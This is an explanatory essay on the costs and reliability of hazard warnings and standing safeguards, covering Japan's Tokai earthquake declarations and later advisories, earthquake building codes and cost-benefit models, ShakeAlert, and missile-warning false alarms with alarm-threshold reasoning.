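The Cabinet Office's *東海地震に係る被害想定の検討結果について*, a study of the damage a Tokai earthquake would do, estimated that one weekday under a declaration would cost ¥170 billion, assuming the declaration lasted three days. The figure rises to ¥345 billion if it includes output that businesses could make up later. A companion Cabinet Office paper, *東海地震に係る被害想定の検討状況について* (2002), explains the difference industry by industry. A machinery plant can make up lost output by working through a later holiday, but a fishing boat cannot recover a lost day's catch, and dairy farmers must milk their cows even during a declaration.

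Closing businesses inside the warning zone cost ¥87.5 billion, nearly four-fifths of the direct losses. Halting the bullet trains, the most dramatic measure, accounted for only about ¥5 billion. The effects on suppliers and customers elsewhere added about ¥60 billion.

The benefit could also be very large. The Japan Times (2003) reported an official estimate that a successful warning would cut deaths from about 10,000 to between 2,000 and 2,400. But the estimate was fragile because, for deaths in collapsing buildings, it relied on an untested assumption that 74% of people would get to safety. Officials took that figure from a survey in Shizuoka Prefecture, which had found that 74% of residents could respond properly to a declaration.

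The Cabinet Office concluded that a declaration would be worth its cost if the earthquake came. It is harder to say how likely the earthquake must be to justify one. A three-day declaration would cost ¥510 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct warning would prevent ¥6 trillion of damage. A declaration would then pay for itself at any probability above 8.5%, by the same formula as for Israel's call-up of reservists, even before counting lives saved. If the region had to stay closed for nine days, the threshold would be about 26%.

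The law's drafters had planned for predictions that were much closer to certain, and the cost of a declaration also pushed officials to wait for certainty. Mogi thought that they might hesitate until the signs were unmistakable, by which time the earthquake might already have happened. He also thought that they might shut down the region when advising caution would have been enough, because the law required officials not to disregard any anomaly. Three Kyoto University engineers, 土屋, 多々納 and 岡田, argued in *東海地震の警戒宣言下において交通規制を主原因とした社会経済損失の計量化* that reducing the losses from a declaration would make it easier to issue one, and they studied whether new transport routes could help. Anthropic's leaders later had a similar problem when crossing a capability threshold would have meant stopping work.

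### Mogi's gray warning

In 1987 Mogi proposed a milder warning, called "gray", for signs that worried experts without convincing them. Trains and cars would slow down, while banks, hospitals and schools stayed open. Residents would secure their furniture and keep the gas turned off. The plan would have avoided most of the direct cost, which came from closing businesses. It would also have protected people less, since anyone in a weak house would probably still have been inside when the shaking began.

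The scientific case for a gray warning was strong. Very few past earthquakes had followed unmistakable signs. There was no reliable record of an earthquake in the Tokai section alone, so nobody knew what the warning signs of one would look like. Much of the area also lay under the sea, where there were too few instruments. Even weather forecasters, who have far more experience, give a percentage chance of rain.

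According to Mogi, officials replied in 1994 that the government should not act unless it knew the situation "in black or white". He resigned as chairman in March 1996 to draw public attention to the problem. The government began revising its plans in 2003, and the Meteorological Agency agreed to issue cautionary information before a full declaration.

### No declaration in 39 years

No prime minister ever issued the declaration, so the system produced no false alarms. But the Tokai earthquake did not come either, so this record is weak evidence of whether the instruments would have worked.

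Other earthquakes gave evidence against relying on prediction. Nobody predicted the magnitude 9 earthquake off northeastern Japan in March 2011, which, with the tsunami it caused, killed nearly 20,000 people. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake had struck the same area two days before, but nobody recognized it as a foreshock. A government panel reported in 2013 that science could not yet predict earthquakes with high certainty, according to *東海地震事前対策資料*, part of the disaster plan of Meguro City, a Tokyo ward.

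Officials took several years to act on this. In 2016 the government was planning to extend the law to the whole Nankai Trough, and The Japan Times (2016) objected in an editorial that there were no scientific grounds for assuming that anyone could predict an earthquake just before it struck. On 1 November 2017 the government stopped issuing its special Tokai information and began reporting on the entire trough. *Study on the Basic Framework of the Operation of the Nankai Trough* (Ohtani and Tanihara, 2023) describes this as a move from "deterministic" prediction to "uncertain" information. The government did not repeal the act, but it stopped operating the measures it had prepared under it.

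### Advisories about raised probability

Under the new system, the Meteorological Agency announces that a great earthquake has become relatively more likely than usual, without predicting one. Under Tokai City's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表時の対応*, for example, local officials gather information and prepare their communications while experts investigate. At the "caution" level they also urge residents to prepare, and at the higher "warning" level they add evacuation measures. The plan's basic principle is that everyone should be ready for a sudden earthquake even without an advisory, and should use any advisory to reduce the damage further.

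The warning level is for cases where part of the trough has already ruptured and the rest may follow. According to a Cabinet Office white paper, this can be expected once in 100 to 150 years. In 1854 the second earthquake came 32 hours after the first, so a week's evacuation would have covered it. The next pair came two years apart, in 1944 and 1946, so the evacuation would have ended long before the second.

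The agency issued its first caution on 8 August 2024, two and a half hours after a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Kyushu, at the trough's western end. Worldwide records suggested that about one in several hundred earthquakes of that size is followed by a great earthquake within a week. The government asked people to continue their normal lives for a week but check their supplies and escape routes. Bullet trains slowed down on part of the line between Tokyo and Osaka, much as Mogi had proposed, and some resorts closed their beaches during the peak summer holidays. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, estimated that cancelled travel would cost nearly ¥200 billion. A week under the old declaration would have cost about ¥1.2 trillion, based on the official figure for its daily cost. The week passed without major disruption, and no great earthquake followed.

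Such an advisory can do little alone. Reuters' *Japan fears megaquake could cost $1.8T, kill 300,000 people* reports a government estimate of about an 80% chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake along the trough in the next 30 years. If the risk is the same every week, that is about 1 in 1,000 per week. An advisory that means a 1 in 200 chance therefore signals a fivefold increase, which seems worth some modest precautions. But if the agency issued five of these in 30 years, the chance that the earthquake would come during one of those five weeks would be only about 2.5%, so nearly all of the danger lies in weeks without an advisory.

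### Two advisories in the north

Japan introduced a similar advisory in December 2022 for the ocean trenches off Hokkaido and northeastern Honshu, because people had missed the foreshock in 2011. An earthquake of magnitude 7 or more there triggers a week of caution. The stated chance of a much larger one in that week is about 1 in 100.

| Advisory | Earthquake that triggered it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
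| 8 August 2024, Nankai Trough | Magnitude 7.0 off Kyushu | No great earthquake in the following week |
| 9 December 2025, northern Japan | Magnitude 7.5 off Aomori | No great earthquake in the following week |
| 20 April 2026, northern Japan | Magnitude 7.7 off the Sanriku coast | No great earthquake in the following week |

*認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表* (菅野, 2026) reports on a survey by Rikuzentakata, a coastal city that the 2011 tsunami devastated. The city asked 1,000 residents what they had done during the April advisory, and 47% replied. About a third of respondents had checked their emergency supplies, a quarter had stayed ready to flee at once, and 31% had done nothing in particular. The true share who did nothing may be higher, because residents who ignored the advisory were probably less likely to answer the survey. The city opened a voluntary shelter on the first night,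 and six people used it.

Still, 90% of those who replied thought the advisory was necessary, and 58% had known its name beforehand, up from 39% in the December survey. Yoshio Nakamura, who heads the city's disaster office, expects people to get used to advisories when nothing happens. He is watching whether they start routinely checking their preparations or assuming they don't need to.

Another earthquake, of magnitude 7.2, struck off Iwate on 25 June, two months after the April advisory. It was much smaller than the kind the advisory covers, but it shows that danger can remain after a week of caution ends. 李 and 梁 (2026), in *日本岩手县近海发生6.1级地震*, report that the Meteorological Agency again urged people to watch for strong shaking for about a week, and that a magnitude 6.1 earthquake followed three days later. J-CAST News' *岩手県沖の空白エリアに「応力」が蓄積 地震発生の「切迫性は徐々に高まってきている可能性」専門家が警鐘* (2026) describes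 an expert's concern that stress is still building in a nearby area that has not ruptured.

People may tolerate false alarms better when each one is short. Japan's separate early-warning system detects earthquakes that have already begun and alerts people seconds before strong shaking arrives. On 16 October 2026 it announced a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. According to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026), the actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 in Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula that people in Japan barely felt. Japan's weather agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes and apologized, and the main harm was some train disruption. A mistaken declaration under the 1978 law could have closed a region for days.

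### Was the prediction program worth having?

Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo and the program's best-known critic, has long argued that it drew attention to one region while earthquakes killed people in others. He pointed out in *Nature* in 2011 that the deadly earthquakes since 1979 had struck places that official hazard maps rated as relatively safe. One of them, in Kobe in 1995, killed about 6,400 people. The pattern has continued since then with the Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026, which struck Kyushu, far from Tokai (CBS News, *Japan earthquake death toll climbs to 34 as hopes wane*, 2026).

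The distribution of instruments supports part of his case. The Tokai region had about 30% of Japan's seismometers and nearly all of its strainmeters and tiltmeters. But spreading them around the country would probably not have saved anyone in Kobe, because nobody has shown that these instruments can predict an earthquake. The greater harm may have been that the government's promise to predict one particular earthquake gave people elsewhere a reason to feel safe and people in Tokai a reason to wait for the announcement.

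Mogi's own example of misplaced attention was the Hamaoka nuclear power plant, near the center of the area where he expected the earthquake. The Chubu Electric company applied to build it in May 1970, seven months after he first described the danger. The government approved it that December and later allowed more reactors. Mogi writes that neither the company nor the government ever consulted him about the site. A few days' warning might have given operators time to shut down the reactors, but the plant would still have been in the area of the expected earthquake. The company closed the plant in May 2011 at the prime minister's request, after the Fukushima disaster.

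Defenders of the program can point to its lasting benefits. The official outline in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Special Measures for Countermeasures against Large-Scale Earthquakes* shows that the act also brought national subsidies for urgent protective works. The money helped build evacuation sites and escape routes, which are useful whether or not anyone predicts the earthquake. Towns and companies in the region also had to write emergency plans. The program's instruments still help scientists monitor the Nankai Trough, although better data can make forecasting look harder. South China Morning Post's *Japan's deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (2026) reports on a seabed study that found the zone where the plates stick together is much more changeable than scientists had believed.

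These benefits are real, but Japan could have paid for evacuation routes without promising to predict an earthquake. Perhaps the promise made the spending easier to win, since a named earthquake expected soon attracts money that a general risk does not. The promise also determined who received the money, and by 2002 the act's special zone covered 263 municipalities in eight prefectures, but not Kobe.

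## Building codes and the price of permanent earthquake protection

Japan's 1978 law could save people only if scientists predicted the earthquake. A building strong enough to survive the shaking protects the people inside even if no one predicted it, so building codes, the legal minimum standards for construction, are a clear example of a standing safeguard. Engineers and economists have spent decades working out what these codes cost and how much strength is worth paying for.

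### What a code requires and who pays

An earthquake code sets how much shaking a new building must withstand at its location. In the United States, the national model code relies on maps from the US Geological Survey. The maps show the level of shaking that each location has a 2% chance of exceeding in 50 years, or about once in 2,500 years. Engineers then have to make the frame, walls and connections strong enough.

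Building codes mainly aim to keep people alive, so a building can meet the code and protect everyone inside but still be too damaged to be worth repairing. Streetsblog SF's *SPUR Talk Building Resilient Cities* (2019) quotes an engineer named Reis on Christchurch, New Zealand, which had two big earthquakes. Reis said that only two buildings out of thousands collapsed, but half of all buildings eventually had to be demolished and the business district became a ghost town. Elsibaie, Zhang and colleagues studied designs that let people return to a building quickly, and their results suggest that these designs could save substantial money on repairs.

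The owner pays for the extra strength and passes some of the cost on to tenants or buyers. As EARTH Magazine's *How much hazard mitigation is enough?* points out, the benefit goes to the whole community. An owner who expects to sell in five years pays the full price for only a small part of the protection, which is a good reason to make the standard compulsory.

Someone also has to enforce the building code, because a defect such as a missing bolt behind a finished wall can go unnoticed until an earthquake. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles, California's Seismic Safety Commission concluded that rigorous enforcement of the codes would have prevented much of the damage.

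Political support for building codes tends to follow disasters. *Risk and Public Policy* (Pate 1979), an early work by the warning-systems engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, describes the cycle. Governments act shortly after an earthquake, but economic pressures make safety a lower priority as memories fade, and the policy is likely to be in poor shape when the next earthquake comes.

### Protecting early or retrofitting late

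Strengthening a building against earthquakes costs least during construction. A builder who adds bolts and bracing to a new house pays mostly for materials and a little more labor. To add them to a finished building, which is called *retrofitting*, workers have to open the walls, work around pipes and wiring, and close everything up again, often after the occupants have moved out.

A new code also leaves existing buildings unchanged. If a city replaces 1% of its buildings each year, only about 18% will meet the new standard after 20 years. This safeguard takes decades to build, so a city can't wait for a warning before starting.

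Waiting lets the owner keep the money for longer, and the owner may learn that the danger is smaller than it seemed. Suppose that protecting a building during construction costs an extra $20,000, while retrofitting it ten years later would cost $100,000. At 5% interest, the owner would need to set aside about $61,000 today to pay for the retrofit. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average if the chance that the building will turn out to need the retrofit is less than about one in three. But this calculation leaves out the risk of an earthquake during those ten years, which favors protecting the building during construction.

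Retrofitting can be hard to justify even where earthquakes are common. In *Disastrous Policy Making* (2010), Joseph Tomasello, a Memphis engineer who opposes strict building codes there, cites the California hospital industry's experience as a warning. He reasons that if retrofits are worth their cost anywhere, they should be in California, and finds it isn't self-evident that they are. His example is better evidence against strengthening old hospitals than against building new ones to resist earthquakes.

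### How much protection is enough

A town could always make its buildings stronger, so it needs some way to decide where to stop. Stein and Stein (2013), in *How good do natural hazard assessments need to be?*, offer a simple model. Seth Stein is an earth scientist at Northwestern University, and Jerome Stein was an economist at Brown. They write n for the level of protection, C(n) for its cost and Q(n) for the losses that the town should still expect. The best level is the one that minimizes the total cost:

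K(n) = C(n) + Q(n)

To find Q(n), take each possible size of earthquake, h, multiply its yearly probability p(h) by the damage L(h, n) it would do at that level of protection, and add up the results:

Q(n) = D × Σ p(h) L(h, n)

The factor D converts a yearly loss into a single sum today. This conversion, called *discounting*, accounts for the interest that money set aside now will earn. At 5% interest, a town can cover $100 of damage next year by saving about $95 today. Covering an average loss of $1 a year for 30 years takes about $15.40, and covering it indefinitely takes $20, which is $1 divided by the interest rate.

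The total cost is lowest where one more unit of protection costs exactly what it saves:

C′(n) = −Q′(n)

Below that level, a little more protection saves more than it costs. Above it, the money would do more good elsewhere.

A hypothetical town expects one bad earthquake every 100 years, which would do $1 billion of damage to unprotected buildings. Its average loss is $10 million a year, or $200 million after multiplying by 20. The costs and remaining losses below are invented and are given in millions of dollars.

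| Level of protection | Cost | Expected loss | Total | Total if the earthquake comes only every 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 120 | 130 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 70 | 95 | 43 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| 4 | 90 | 25 | 115 | 96 |
| 5 | 190 | 15 | 205 | 194 |

The town should stop at level 3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 costs $25 million and saves $30 million, but moving to level 4 costs another $40 million and saves only $15 million. Level 5 prevents the most damage, but it costs so much that doing nothing would be better.

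In practice the town won't know how often the earthquake comes. If it plans for one every 100 years and the truth is every 400, it will choose level 3 and pay $60 million in all, $10 million more than if it had built no protection. If it plans for every 400 years and the truth is every 100, it will choose level 1 and face a total of $130 million, which is far less than with no protection but $40 million more than with the best choice. Level 2 comes within $5 million of the best result in both cases. Stein and Stein similarly suggest choosing an estimate between the extremes. They also find it encouraging that imperfect protection usually beats none, as long as planners don't overestimate the danger by too much.

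The answer also depends on the interest rate. At 1%, D would be 100 instead of 20, so future damage would count five times as much and level 4 would be worth its cost. The model leaves out deaths unless somebody puts a monetary value on them.

### What a dollar of protection saves

The National Institute of Building Sciences, an organization that Congress chartered, has estimated these returns for the United States. It compares what a measure costs with the losses it should prevent and reports the ratio as a national average. For earthquakes, National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) gives these figures:

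| Measure | Saved per $1 spent |
|---|---|
| Adopting an up-to-date code | $12 |
| Building new structures beyond the code | $4 |
| Retrofitting buildings | $13 |
| Retrofitting utilities | $3 |
| Federal grants for protective work | $3 |

The high return on retrofits is consistent with the case for protecting early, because a benefit-cost ratio doesn't show how much a measure costs. If $20,000 of extra strength in a new building prevents $240,000 of losses, the ratio is 12 to 1. A $100,000 retrofit of a very weak building could prevent $1.3 million of losses and reach 13 to 1, although the original builder could have prevented most of those losses for much less. A retrofit program can also start with the most dangerous buildings, which raises its average return.

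The $4 return on going beyond the code suggests that the code requires too little strength, at least on average. Under the Steins' rule, builders should keep adding strength until the last dollar spent prevents only one dollar of losses. But a high average return doesn't mean that the last step was worth its cost. In the imaginary town, level 4 prevents $175 million of losses for $90 million, a ratio of almost 2 to 1, even though the last $40 million spent prevents only $15 million of losses.

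There are reasons to treat the institute's figures with some caution. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation saves* says that three federal agencies and four private sponsors paid for the study, and that the institute brings together the building industry, consumers and government. Some of those groups earn money from stricter construction. This doesn't make the estimates wrong, and even if the true return were several times lower than 12 to 1, it could still justify a code. The bigger difficulty is that the ratios vary from place to place, so a national average for earthquakes doesn't show what a city with fewer of them should do.

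### The Memphis dispute

Memphis, Tennessee, lies near the New Madrid seismic zone, which produced very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812. USGS maps show shaking in Memphis at nearly Californian levels. Brookings' *Seattle isn’t the only metro bracing for another big earthquake* lists a value of 120% of the force of gravity for Memphis, compared with 160% for Los Angeles and 60% for Seattle.

Seth Stein thinks building to match those values would be "a colossal waste of money". Scientific American's *Is Money Wasted Preparing for a Major Midwest Quake?* reports that his team measured the region with GPS and found no evidence that the ground was warping ahead of another great earthquake. Stein, Tomasello and Andrew Newman set out the case in 2003. According to ScienceBlog's *Should Memphis build for California-style earthquakes?* (2003), they wanted communities to compare the costs and benefits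 of several levels of earthquake-resistant construction before choosing one, and did not oppose all such construction.

Much of their case depends on the maps measuring shaking that comes once in 2,500 years. That shaking may be similarly violent in two cities even if smaller but still damaging earthquakes are far more common in one of them. The city with more earthquakes has higher expected losses and should buy more protection. In the example above, going from one earthquake every 100 years to one every 400 lowered the best choice from level 3 to level 1.

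The price of compliance matters just as much. In a local television report, *Proposed earthquake building codes get researchers, commissioners shaking*, Tomasello says the code adds 10 to 15% to the cost of a home because an engineer has to design special wall panels. On a $300,000 house, 10% is $30,000. To justify that at 5% interest, the code would have to prevent an average of $1,500 of losses a year. If a damaging earthquake comes once in 500 years, the code would have to prevent $750,000 of losses per house in each one. That is more than the house is worth, so saving lives would have to account for much of the benefit. If the code added only 1%, preventing $75,000 of damage would be enough. Tomasello opposes the code, so his figure may be high, and the dispute can't be settled without a reliable estimate of the cost.

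Tomasello (2010), in *Building Code Seismic Safety Provisions*, also notes that no earthquake has ever caused a building in the county to collapse. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Memphis did not exist in 1811. NIST (2013), the US standards agency, cites signs of several large earthquakes before that date and considers the risk to life in the region high. The geological record and the GPS measurements are hard to reconcile, and a city that relies on the wrong one will either waste money or leave people in danger.

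The two sides are closer than their language suggests once lives are given a dollar value. Suppose a repeat of the 1811 earthquake would kill 3,500 people in the Memphis area and happens once in 500 years. At $10 million per life, preventing all those deaths would be worth about $70 million a year, which has a present value of $1.4 billion. Stein's side says the stricter code could cost billions, so modest changes in either estimate could change whether the code is worth its cost.

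Art Frankel, a USGS seismologist, objected when Memphis allowed a lower design level. In *The balance*, a message to an earthquake mailing list, Frankel (2008) wrote that the new level was well below the shaking to expect from a repeat of the 1811 and 1812 earthquakes, and even below what people in Memphis had reported during a magnitude 6 earthquake in Arkansas in 1843. He suggested that Tomasello tell the city's residents this and ask what they thought. That is a fair challenge, since cost-benefit analysis can't determine how much risk people should have to accept. But residents would also need to know what the stronger houses would cost them.

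In 2010 the county was enforcing a 1999 code with local changes. It adopted the national guidelines in 2012, but county commissioners later advanced an ordinance to relax them. The strength of a new house in Memphis has therefore depended partly on the year it was built.

### Stronger buildings or better predictions

In the late 1970s, Paté-Cornell, then publishing as Marie-Elisabeth Paté, and her supervisor at Stanford, Haresh Shah, compared building codes with earthquake prediction. In *Public Policy in Earthquake Effects Mitigation*, Pate (1978) modeled the deaths and damage that earthquakes would cause in the San Francisco Bay Area over 50 years, including those from landslides, floods from broken dams, and *liquefaction*, in which wet ground loses its strength. She then estimated the reduction from stricter codes and from a prediction program that would sometimes be wrong but would improve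 with research.

For each option, Paté added up the costs to society, including disruption from false predictions, and subtracted the damage avoided. She divided this net cost by the number of lives saved to get a cost per life saved, which she could compare with spending on health or road safety without putting a price on life.

She found that prediction would save more lives than better codes, at about a quarter of the cost per life. Kolba and Yuan (2015) give her results in 1978 dollars in *Probabilistic Analysis of the Economic Impact of Earthquake Prediction Systems*. The prediction program would save 2,943 lives at a net cost of $4.6 billion, or $1.56 million per life. Better codes would save 412 lives for $2.58 billion, or $6.3 million per life. Schulze, Brookshire and colleagues (1990), in *Should We Try to Predict the Next Great U.S. Earthquake?*, also favored prediction for Los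 Angeles, provided it achieved the success rates the USGS hoped for.

No such prediction program exists yet, because nobody has learned to predict earthquakes. If it had saved only a quarter as many lives for the same money, it would have lost its advantage over building codes. The model's estimate of lives saved was generous. Under the parameters that Kolba and Yuan took from Paté's work, earthquakes would kill about 310 people a year on average without warnings, and predictions would prevent about 228 of those deaths, nearly three in four.

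The assumed death toll may have been too high as well. Gobbato, Shome and Woo (2017), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of a Public Californian Earthquake Early Warning System*, count just over 200 earthquake deaths in all of California in 60 years. Sixty years without a catastrophe doesn't rule one out, and most of the deaths in Paté's model come from rare, very large earthquakes. But Ingólfsson (1994), in *Earthquake Forecasts*, looked at who died in the 1989 and 1994 California earthquakes and concluded that common estimates of deaths in a great earthquake could be 4 to 15 times too high. If earthquakes would kill fewer people than assumed, both codes and predictions would cost more per life saved.

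Kolba and Yuan put the cost of prediction at $3.3 million per life by averaging the cost per life across possible futures. Paté's method, which divides the average cost by the average number of lives saved, seems better for a public budget. Suppose a $10 million program saves one life in half of all cities and nine in the other half. A hundred cities would spend $1 billion and save about 500 people, or $2 million per life. Kolba and Yuan's method would give about $5.6 million, because it weights all cities equally even though the program saves nine times as many people in some as in others.

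Paté's comparison was still useful because it showed what prediction would be worth if it worked. It was less useful as a guide to spending because the two options carried different kinds of risk. Engineers already knew how to build stronger houses, whereas the prediction program depended on a scientific discovery.

### A few seconds' notice

The USGS runs ShakeAlert, a warning system like Japan's, whose electronic alerts travel faster than an earthquake's damaging waves and arrive seconds before them. It began sending public alerts in California in 2019 and in Oregon and Washington in 2021.

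The warning is shortest where the danger is usually greatest. Gobbato and colleagues, who worked for the risk-modeling firm RMS, estimate one second of notice 25 kilometers from the epicenter, 8 seconds at 50 kilometers and 22 seconds at 100. Places closer in are in a "blind zone" and get no warning. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) report in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* that when a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California, people had at most 5 to 55 seconds before potentially damaging shaking. Messages also take time to reach phones. In *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance*, Saunders and Wald (2025) found many reports of late or missing alerts and of less notice than the system's timing implied.

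Even 8 seconds of warning is enough to get under a sturdy table in the same room. That can prevent falls and injuries from toppling furniture, which matter most for older people. Automatic systems can open fire station doors before the frames jam, and people may have time to turn off a gas flame. Ingólfsson estimated that a minute's warning could prevent 45% of deaths, but only if everyone immediately took the best possible action. Gobbato and colleagues expected a smaller benefit in California, where warnings would save slightly over 50 lives and prevent several hundred serious injuries in 30 years.

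They estimate that the system would cost $38 million to install and $16.1 million a year to run. Over 30 years that comes to about $520 million, or roughly $10 million per life saved, which is also the value they place on a life. But the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* reports that by 2018 the USGS expected running costs to start at about $40 million a year. That would be $1.2 billion over 30 years, or $24 million per life saved.

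Those sums understate the case for ShakeAlert because they compare the cost of a three-state system with the deaths it prevents in one state, and they leave out injuries and fires. For one large earthquake in southern California, Gobbato and colleagues consider about 1,600 fires with an average loss of $25 million each. If alerts prevented 1% of those fires, they would save $400 million. With a 10% chance of that earthquake in 30 years, the expected saving is $40 million, enough to pay for installation. The 1% is an assumption, and the case for alerts is less clear-cut than the case for building codes.

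ShakeAlert rarely reports an earthquake that didn't happen. Of the 95 events it rated at magnitude 4.5 or more between October 2019 and September 2023, 94 were real, according to *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system*. Missed earthquakes are a bigger problem. The Congressional Research Service counts 41 public alerts in the same period and 12 missed earthquakes of at least that magnitude. The alerts were for earthquakes that did little damage, so they are limited evidence of how the system would perform in a great earthquake.

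On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the false alert to a combination of problems. Such a mistake is embarrassing, but most people lose only a minute taking cover. Because false alarms do so little harm, the USGS can set the threshold for public alerts below the level at which damage is likely, in case the system underestimates an earthquake.

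An earthquake alert works best in a building that stays standing. Gobbato and colleagues assume that an alert saves nobody in a collapsed building, because even the best shelter inside would not prevent crushing or suffocation. Suppose an earthquake would kill 100 people in collapsing buildings and 20 through falls and flying objects. An alert that prevented half of the deaths from falls and flying objects would save 10 people, while a building code that prevented nine-tenths of the collapse deaths would save 90, and people in the stronger buildings could still use the alert. The alert also doesn't reduce damage to the buildings, so their owners face the same repairs.

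Alerts have one advantage over codes in that they can reach millions of people within a few years of a decision to build the system. USGS's *Phase 1 technical implementation plan* (2025) estimates that the first phase of an expansion to Alaska would cost $66 million, plus $12 million a year. A city that tightens its code today will still have many weak buildings decades from now. Alerts offer the people in them some protection in the meantime, though they help least in the buildings most likely to collapse.

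## The reliability of missile warning and storm-surge barriers

A false earthquake alert does little harm, but a false warning of a nuclear attack could lead a government to start a war by mistake. A missile-warning system therefore has to avoid false alarms as well as missed attacks. A storm-surge barrier is a movable gate that keeps the sea out of a river mouth. Closing it needlessly delays ships for some hours, while failing to close it could flood a city. Engineers in both fields have tried to work out how often these triggered safeguards will fail.

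### Four policies for responding to a missile attack

The United States watches for missiles with satellites and radars, which send their data through computers and communication links to the people who would decide on a response. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) models this system and compares four policies. *Launch on impact* means responding only after warheads have landed, while *launch on warning* means firing as soon as sensors report an attack. *Launch on attack assessment* and *launch under attack* fall between these two.

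For each policy, the model gives the probability of an accidental nuclear strike and the probability that the country could not respond to a real attack, either because its warning and command system had malfunctioned or because the attack had destroyed part of its forces. The calculation includes permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working without an authorization code. Waiting for impact nearly removes the risk of responding to a false alarm, but it gives the enemy time to destroy missiles and command posts. Firing on warning has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

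The same trade-off appears with just two sensors. Suppose each misses 1% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If leaders act when either sensor reports an attack, they will miss one attack in 10,000 but face about two false alarms every 1,000 days. If they wait for both to agree, they will face one false alarm every million days but miss about 2% of attacks.

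### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate sensor gives mostly false alarms when attacks are very rare. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. With one of the sensors above, the probability that an alarm is real is

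(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

In this example, leaders should expect about one attack and 100 false alarms in 100,000 days. An officer who treats an alarm as probably false is therefore reasoning correctly, but would be wrong about once in a hundred alarms.

If a second, independent sensor also reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real rises from 1% to about 91%. This increase depends on the sensors being independent. If the second sensor repeated one in ten of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both used the same computer, the probability would rise to only about 9%.

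The answer also depends on what leaders believed beforehand. If they put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000, as they might during a crisis, a single alarm from the same sensor would raise it to about 50%. A technical fault that is harmless in a quiet year could therefore be very dangerous during a crisis.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computer. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. They concluded within minutes that the alarm was false, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

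On 3 June 1980, displays at American command centers showed a changing number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that there was no attack. A failed computer chip had replaced zeros with twos in messages that gave the number of missiles detected. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

The sensors had worked all three times, and the faults were in the equipment that processed or passed on their data. Sättele (2015), in *Quantifying the Reliability and Effectiveness of Early Warning Systems for Natural Hazards*, distinguishes *technical reliability*, which depends on whether components work, from *inherent reliability*, which is how well a working system tells a hazard from noise. She found no published analysis of a natural-hazard warning system that covered both. The calculation above covers only sensor errors, so it would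 have understated the risk of a false alarm in 1979.

Officers could dismiss these alarms because they had another way to reach the sensor stations and little reason to expect an attack on those days. After the 1979 incident, the United States built a separate facility for testing warning software, so that simulated attacks would no longer run on the live system.

### Forces that can wait

A country depends less on warning if its forces can survive a first strike. A missile in a silo stays in a known place, and an enemy missile can reach it in about half an hour. That puts pressure on leaders to launch before they are sure that an attack is real. A submarine hidden at sea is much harder to destroy, so leaders can wait before launching its missiles.

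Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads on land and an attack would destroy 90% of them. If the country waits for impact, it will have 100 left to retaliate with. If it has another 1,000 on submarines at sea, it will have 1,100. Launching early would still save 900 warheads, but the country no longer needs them to retaliate, and an attacker who knows this has less reason to strike.

The submarines are a standing safeguard that makes the speed of the triggered one less important. The country pays for them every year, including for keeping some at sea. They also need a way to receive orders after an attack, because their missiles are useless if the command system has failed. Paté-Cornell and Neu included that kind of failure, although they called their treatment of surviving forces very crude.

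### Choosing an alarm threshold

A year later, *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) set out a general method for designing warning systems. It combines models of the signal, of how people respond given what they remember of past alerts, and of the consequences. People's responses also depend on their attitude to risk, the harm they expect and how much trouble it is to respond. Sättele explains that Paté-Cornell applied the method to fire detection in buildings, using a decision tree that analysts can update after each event.

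In simplified form, the yearly benefit of an alarm is

B = f × L × d × r × u − m × c

Here f is the number of real events a year, and L is the loss each one causes if there is no warning. The alarm detects a share d of events, a share r of people respond, and the lead time lets them avoid a share u of the harm. There are m false alarms a year, and each causes a loss of c.

In an imaginary hotel, a serious fire happens once every ten years and costs $5 million, and each false alarm costs $2,000.

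| Alarm sounds at | Fires detected | People who respond | Harm they can still avoid | False alarms a year | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smoke | 99% | 40% | 90% | 20 | $138,000 |
| Moderate smoke | 95% | 80% | 80% | 4 | $296,000 |
| Dense smoke | 80% | 95% | 40% | 0.5 | $151,000 |

The most sensitive setting detects nearly every fire but is the worst choice, because most guests have learned to ignore the alarm. If 95% of them responded no matter how often the alarm had been wrong, this setting would be the best, at about $383,000. Anyone who sets a threshold without considering people's memory of past alarms will tend to make the alarm too sensitive.

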